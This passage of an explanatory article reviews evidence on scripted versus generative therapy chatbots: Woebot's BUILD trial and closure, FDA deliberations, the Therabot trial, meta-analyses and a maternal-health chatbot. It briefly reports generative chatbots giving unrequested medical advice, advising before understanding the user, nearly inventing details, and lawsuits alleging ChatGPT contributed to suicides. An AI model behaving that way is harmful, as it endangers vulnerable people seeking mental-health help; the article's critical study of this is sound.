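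Even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty about the true failure rate. If each reply fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". For BUILD, this upper limit is 3/2,207, or 0.14 percent, which is one failure in about 736 replies.

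That limit is too optimistic, because replies to the same user are not independent. One person's way of writing, or one unusual problem, can cause several bad replies in a row, as happened with the Spanish ones. A more cautious calculation counts users instead of replies. None of the 81 users received a failing reply, which is compatible with up to about 3.7 percent of users (3/81), or one in 27, receiving one during two weeks. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial was too small to establish that, and it excluded some of the people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous.

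The grading also favored the company, whose staff wrote the rules, built the guardrails and judged the replies. All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health when they conducted the study, the company paid for it, and the data are confidential, though researchers can request access. Two people graded each reply and should have caught plain violations, but outsiders might have chosen stricter rules. Campellone and colleagues concluded that no safety-related hallucination had occurred, and Darcy wrote that her team saw no hallucinations. But the four rules did not cover factual accuracy, and the hangover reply came close to inventing a detail about the user's evening.

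The review also does not show how well the system detected people in danger. It covered what the LLM wrote, so a worrying message that the classifier missed would not have counted as a failure if the reply was inoffensive. The classifier flagged no messages from 75 percent of the generative group and 83 percent of the scripted group. Campellone and colleagues do not report how many of its warnings were correct or how many worrying messages it missed.

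It is also hard to know how much the guardrails helped. All of them were in place for every generated reply, and the participants may have sent few messages likely to provoke an inappropriate one. Campellone and colleagues proposed a study that would remove the guardrails one at a time to measure what each contributed.

### Why better understanding made so little difference

Darcy thought that Woebot's confirming questions had made accuracy less important, and that users might find them empathic. She told The TED AI Show that when users trust a chatbot and don't feel judged by it, "maybe the accuracy doesn't matter so much". She also argued in her post that the CBT exercises depended on the user's effort, so a cleverer chatbot would not necessarily improve them.

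The results fit this explanation well. The scripted version misread almost a third of problems and still got the same final bond score as the generative version. Darcy also suspected that LLMs would make people more engaged, but BUILD gave this little support, since the generative group had fewer sessions and exchanges.

There are other good explanations. Two weeks may be too short for small misunderstandings to become tiresome, and Darcy called it "a ridiculously short time in psychotherapy". The app also had few features. However well the LLM understood a problem, the only tool it could offer was the Thought Challenger. Better understanding would help more if the LLM had more exercises to choose from.

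Participants also saw little generated text. The 2,207 replies came to about 27 per person, while people in that group averaged 267 exchanges. If each exchange contained one message from Woebot, the LLM wrote about a tenth of Woebot's messages. The generated lines had to follow strict rules within a conversation that followed a fixed plan. Darcy acknowledged that the "LLM-infusion" might not have gone far enough. We can therefore learn little from BUILD about a chatbot that generates most of its conversation, such as Therabot, which other researchers tested in a later trial.

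Linda Michaels, a Chicago psychologist and co-founder of the Psychotherapy Action Network, objected to the trial before its results were known. In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health?*, she called user satisfaction "a fairly meaningless metric" for judging whether a treatment works. People can like their therapist, or be satisfied with what the therapist said, without getting better. She considered a two-week period equally meaningless for therapy and thought both choices suited a company looking for a quicker way to develop a product it could sell.

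Michaels was right that BUILD could not show whether either version was an effective treatment. But the trial's registration described it as a source of preliminary data on satisfaction and feasibility, for developing the product and planning a larger randomized trial with enough people for statistical tests. It made sense to check that people would tolerate the system, and that it did nothing terrible, before paying for the larger trial. Her objection applies more strongly to anyone who cites the equal satisfaction scores as proof that LLMs add nothing to therapy, because an LLM could help people more without their liking the app more.

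### The follow-up study

Darcy announced in early 2024 that the company had just begun enrolling people in its next study. She expected LLMs to help select "the right technique for the right person at the right time", and wrote that the study would test this.

She did not name the study, but it was almost certainly the *Potency and Precision Investigation* listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which concerned "precision interventions" and began at about the same time. According to Syfrah (2024), the first participant joined on March 13, 2024, and the study ended on May 9. Participants had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety and used the app for four weeks. The main outcome was the full working alliance, not only the bond. The registry lists 203 participants, but Lindus Health (2024), which ran this study too, announced that 242 had enrolled.

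Woebot's replies in this study came from a list. The registration mentions natural language processing, the general term for software that handles human language, but not LLMs. An LLM may have helped choose the replies but did not write them. Everyone used the same version of the app, so the study could look for links between users' characteristics and their use of Woebot, but could not compare LLMs with the older classifiers. The company posted the results to the registry on February 19, 2025. BUILD was meant to prepare for a larger randomized trial, but the company instead followed it with this study, which had no comparison group and no generated text.

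## The app's closure and the evidence since, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Woebot Health emailed its users that it would retire the app on June 30. They could download their conversations until that day, and the company promised to anonymize all account data after July 31, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

Darcy explained the decision to Mario Aguilar, a reporter at the medical news outlet STAT. In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, Aguilar (2025) reported that she blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization, which a company needs before it can sell software as a treatment for a disorder. Meeting these requirements had been a problem even before the company started working out how to add generative AI to Woebot. Generative AI added another problem, because the FDA had not told developers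 how to test and validate products that use LLMs. Darcy decided to close the app rather than keep struggling with the regulations.

The company had already worked for years toward FDA authorization. In 2021 the FDA gave a "breakthrough device" designation to WB001, an eight-week Woebot program for postpartum depression. The designation offers closer contact with the agency and a faster review, but not permission to market the product. Woebot Health also raised $90 million from investors that year. Clinical evidence is slow to produce and publish. Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues (2026) published *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety*, a randomized trial of a postpartum version, more than 15 months after the app had closed.

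### Did scripts lose to ChatGPT?

A common explanation for the closure is that people stopped wanting scripted chatbots once they could talk to ChatGPT. Many people did turn to LLMs. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a survey of US adults in which 24 percent had used LLMs for mental-health support. It also cites a survey in which nearly half of people with an ongoing psychological condition had used AI chatbots for this purpose.

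But this does not fit Darcy's account very well. She said the trouble with the FDA began before the company tried to add generative features, and a scripted product had to meet the agency's requirements too. Woebot was also no longer competing directly for people browsing an app store. Darcy told Schweizer Monat that the app was no longer free to everyone there because the company was working with regulators. The interview probably dates from 2024, because the interviewer called a book published in February of that year new.

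Darcy was also Woebot's founder, and it is more comfortable for a founder to blame a regulator than to say that customers preferred something else. Hospitals and insurers might have been reluctant to pay for Woebot when patients had ChatGPT at home. The two explanations could both be true. A company that promises to treat depression has to satisfy the FDA, while one that sells a general assistant and makes no medical claims mostly does not, so ChatGPT could reach people in distress without the expense that Darcy said had ended Woebot. The closure is poor evidence that scripted therapy worked less well.

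Woebot Health was already selling to enterprises before the app closed. It made deals with a payroll company, a virtual clinic and the Ohio hospital system Akron Children's in 2023, and with the New Jersey provider Virtua Health in 2024. The app closed about halfway through the three-year Akron agreement. Other accounts get this order wrong by suggesting that the company gave up on consumers and moved to enterprise sales. AI Health Guide's *Woebot Review 2026*, for example, describes the closure as that of the "consumer-facing app". Aguilar called Woebot the company's core product, and according to Agentic Directory's *Woebot*, which relays the company's notice, nobody can open a new account or get into an old one.

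The company survived the app's closure. Darcy told Aguilar that nine people were working on something new and that this time they would avoid the FDA. A company can usually do that by selling a wellness product that doesn't claim to treat a disorder. The choice is awkward for Darcy, who argued in 2023 that independent experts should weigh the benefits and risks of such products, although that argument did not commit her to the FDA's process.

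Her position on generated text seems to have changed less than the closure might suggest. In 2023 she had said "not yet", and by 2025 her company had tried to work out how to put generative AI into Woebot. But she now emphasized a different obstacle. Her essay had concentrated on faults in the text, whereas she complained to STAT that nobody had said how a company could prove that an LLM product was good enough. This complaint follows from her fidelity argument, because if clinicians cannot read every reply in advance, the company needs some other proof of safety and must know which proof the regulator will accept.

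### What the FDA has asked for

The FDA took up this question in November 2025, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held a public meeting on generative AI in mental-health devices. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) describes the meeting's main example, a hypothetical LLM therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depressive disorder. The committee made recommendations on the evidence a company should have before selling such a device, monitoring afterward, labeling, and how the device should fit into a patient's other care. The FDA does not have to follow its committees' advice, and advice about a hypothetical product falls short of the guidance Darcy had wanted.

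The first two items are much harder to satisfy with generated text. A trial of a scripted chatbot tests the same lines that customers will later receive. In a trial of an LLM, participants see only a small sample of what it could write, and a later change to the underlying model can alter its replies to everyone. Monitoring after release therefore matters more for LLMs. It would also help with scripted chatbots such as Tessa, which the vendor changed without the clinical team noticing.

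Developers can gather some of the evidence with simulated patients. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) used artificial users and clinical experts to examine how well a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o delivered behavioral activation, a structured treatment that encourages people with depression to do more rewarding things. The study tested treatment fidelity, which Darcy thought scripts could better guarantee. Experts can assess many simulated conversations before any patient uses the chatbot, though artificial users may be more predictable than real ones.

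In December 2025 the FDA cleared an app that divides the work between fixed rules and an LLM, but it is for diabetes care. The app, from the company UpDoc, talks patients through changes to their insulin under a plan set by their own doctor. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and an LLM handles the conversation. When Steptoe wrote about the app in 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that used AI, none of them for mental health.

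UpDoc's design would be difficult to copy in therapy. A badly worded sentence about insulin does little damage if the dose is right, because the dose is the treatment. In CBT, the questions are a large part of the treatment, so if a developer fixed the decisions and let an LLM write the words, the LLM would still be generating much of the treatment. Woebot Health's policy in 2023 was close to the reverse, with people writing the words.

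### Therabot

The best-known evidence for therapy by generative AI comes from Therabot, a chatbot from the laboratory of Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (August 2026) still described it as the first generative mental-health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. Jacobson's team trained it on vignettes and transcripts they had written to illustrate good responses. People had also written Woebot's lines, but Therabot composed new replies from what it had learned.

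The trial, published in NEJM AI in 2025, recruited 210 adults who had marked symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waitlist. Among people with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waitlist after four weeks. The gap was about the same at eight weeks, and the effect was large, at 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. Users rated their working alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

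These results are much better than Woebot's in 2017, when the difference in depression was 0.44 standard deviations. However, the trial cannot show that generated text caused the improvement, because the people on the waitlist got no treatment from the study. The 3.5-point difference therefore includes the effects of everything Therabot's users received: the therapeutic exercises, daily access to something that responded, the expectation of getting better and the knowledge that a research team was looking after them. A scripted chatbot could have provided most of that. Waitlists can also make a treatment look better than it is, because people who have been promised help later may put off looking for it elsewhere. In Woebot's first trial, the comparison group received an ebook, so the two effect sizes are not directly comparable.

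To isolate the value of generated text, researchers would have to give the comparison group a scripted chatbot with the same exercises and supervision. BUILD used this design, but it was too small and too short to settle the question.

Supervision matters a good deal when interpreting Therabot's safety. The Associated Press's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast moving and complicated landscape* reports that a person monitored every interaction and intervened if a response was harmful or departed from the evidence. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate Therabot had written, such as medical advice. If each correction concerned a different person, about one user in eight received a reply that the researchers felt they had to correct. This is a modest number for a system that wrote all its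 own replies to people with serious symptoms, but staff could not read every conversation on an app with a million users. The trial shows that a supervised generative chatbot can help people, but Jacobson told the Associated Press that larger studies were needed to establish whether it worked for large numbers of people.

### Comparing the two kinds of chatbot

Few trials have compared scripted and generative chatbots directly, so researchers have mostly had to compare the results of separate trials. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, pooled 15 studies published from 2020 to 2025, nine of rule-based chatbots and six of generative ones. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the chatbot group improved more.

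| Symptoms | Rules-based: *g* (95% interval) | Studies | Generative: *g* (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 8 | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 3 |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 8 | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) | 5 |

The data are compatible with either kind of chatbot being better at relieving depression. Only the first result, for scripted chatbots, is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that LLMs are ineffective. Their estimates are higher but come from so few studies that the intervals range from considerable harm to a very large benefit.

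This comparison would be indirect even with more studies. Some trials compared a chatbot with no treatment, others with a self-help book or human care, and a chatbot will look more effective when compared with no treatment than with a counselor. Two of the 15 studies did not randomize their participants. Du and colleagues also excluded studies of people at risk of suicide, so their results provide little evidence about the patients for whom a bad reply would matter most. Four of the five authors worked for a technology company in Beijing.

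A larger meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, has since narrowed the estimate for generative chatbots. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes its results. The pooled effect on depression was −0.21, where a negative number means that symptoms fell. The 95 percent interval ran from −0.41 to −0.02, but a more cautious statistical method widened it to include zero. If depression scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 6 points, an effect of 0.21 is a little over one point on the 27-point PHQ-9. The effect on anxiety was −0.14 and not significant. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and only two had a low risk. Few trials followed people for more than three months, and most reported little about safety.

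The effect on depression is close to Du and colleagues' 0.27 for rules-based chatbots. This makes it unlikely that generated text has so far produced a dramatic improvement across trials, whatever Therabot achieved against a waitlist. It doesn't establish that the two kinds of chatbot are equally good, for the same reasons that the earlier comparison couldn't. Yesil, a physician who runs a health AI company, went further and warned that health systems might pay for LLMs when simpler rules-based products achieve equivalent results. That may be right, but proving it would require trials designed to test equivalence.

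The review did find that generative chatbots kept people more engaged and seemed more empathic than rules-based ones, but they had no advantage in working alliance over other chatbots or conversational programs. BUILD's bond scores had shown no advantage either.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a 2026 meta-analysis, again shows the difference between depression and anxiety, though its pooled results do not explain it. The chatbots had a moderate pooled effect on depression, 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies, and practically none on anxiety across eight.

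Some newer trials have used better comparisons, but not all of them compare a generative chatbot with a scripted one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. This trial can test whether designing an LLM for therapy is worthwhile, but not whether a script would have done as well, because both chatbots generated their text.

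### A null result in pregnancy and early parenthood

In November 2026 a large trial of a maternal health chatbot found no effect on depression or anxiety. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) described the study, published in JAMA Network Open. The researchers enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half received the chatbot and half received a children's book every month. After a year, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher on a 21-point anxiety scale and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9. The 95 percent intervals rule out an average benefit of much more than one point on either scale.

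The chatbot was generative, so its disappointing result does not add to those for scripted chatbots. It was almost certainly Rosie, a University of Maryland project. Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*, a copy of a trial registration, lists the same planned number of participants, age limit and comparison with monthly children's books.

Rosie was designed mainly to give information and was not a therapist either. Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) tested a Spanish version on 30 people in *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*. To answer a question, the software searched a library of passages from health authorities, picked the ten most relevant and had a small LLM write an answer from them. It highlighted sentences that closely matched the sources and linked to the originals. The researchers hoped that reducing uncertainty would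 reduce anxiety.

The English version in the large trial may have worked somewhat differently, but its purpose was probably the same. According to its registration, the trial also accepted healthy volunteers, and people with few symptoms have little room to improve. In the Spanish pilot, the Rosie group had an average starting anxiety score of only 3.3 out of 21. The null result is good evidence that a year's access to a generative health-information chatbot does not improve the average new mother's mental health, but it is weak evidence about generated CBT for people who are already depressed.

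The trial's more troubling, though uncertain, finding was that people who used the chatbot more had higher anxiety scores. Anxious people may have asked more questions, or the answers may have given users more to worry about, and the study could not tell which.

### Harm from general-purpose chatbots

Most people who confide in an LLM use a general assistant rather than anything like Therabot. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. This figure measures how many people in danger use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to relatives' suicides. Even if courts upheld these claims, individual cases could not establish how often such harm occurs.

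Controlled comparisons are better evidence of how the chatbots behave. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave two fictional cases to general-purpose chatbots and to 17 licensed therapists. The therapists did more to get the person to elaborate, while the chatbots offered more reassurance, explanations and suggestions. The researchers judged the chatbots unsuitable for mental-health conversations, especially in a crisis, partly because they gave advice before finding out enough about the person.

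This is close to Darcy's complaint that LLMs kept "butting in", but it adds a comparison with humans. The test used only two written cases, though, and nobody followed real patients to see whether the advice hurt them. The models tested are also older than those people use at the end of 2026.

The finding applies only partly to purpose-built systems. A developer can instruct an LLM to ask before advising, block certain topics and refer people in danger to a human. These general assistants had not been set up to do this as a therapy product would. BUILD's generative version followed such rules without a recorded violation, though mostly in short, tightly planned exchanges. Therabot wrote much more freely and sometimes gave medical advice despite being designed for therapy. Guardrails probably reduce the faults Scholich and colleagues observed, but the trials do not show that guardrails eliminate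 them.

One developer decided that purpose-built chatbots were not enough. Joe Braidwood, a technology executive, launched the therapy app Yara AI in 2024, according to *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025). His company tried to train its chatbots with the help of mental-health experts. In November 2025 he announced that he had closed the app, writing that when someone in crisis reaches out, "AI becomes dangerous. Not just inadequate. Dangerous", as quoted in *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025).

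Braidwood's statement is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it deserves some weight because he gave up his product over it. He was concerned about people in acute danger. BUILD had largely excluded such people, and Therabot's researchers had staff watching over them. The BBC's and CBS's tests of Woebot had shown that a script does not solve that problem either.
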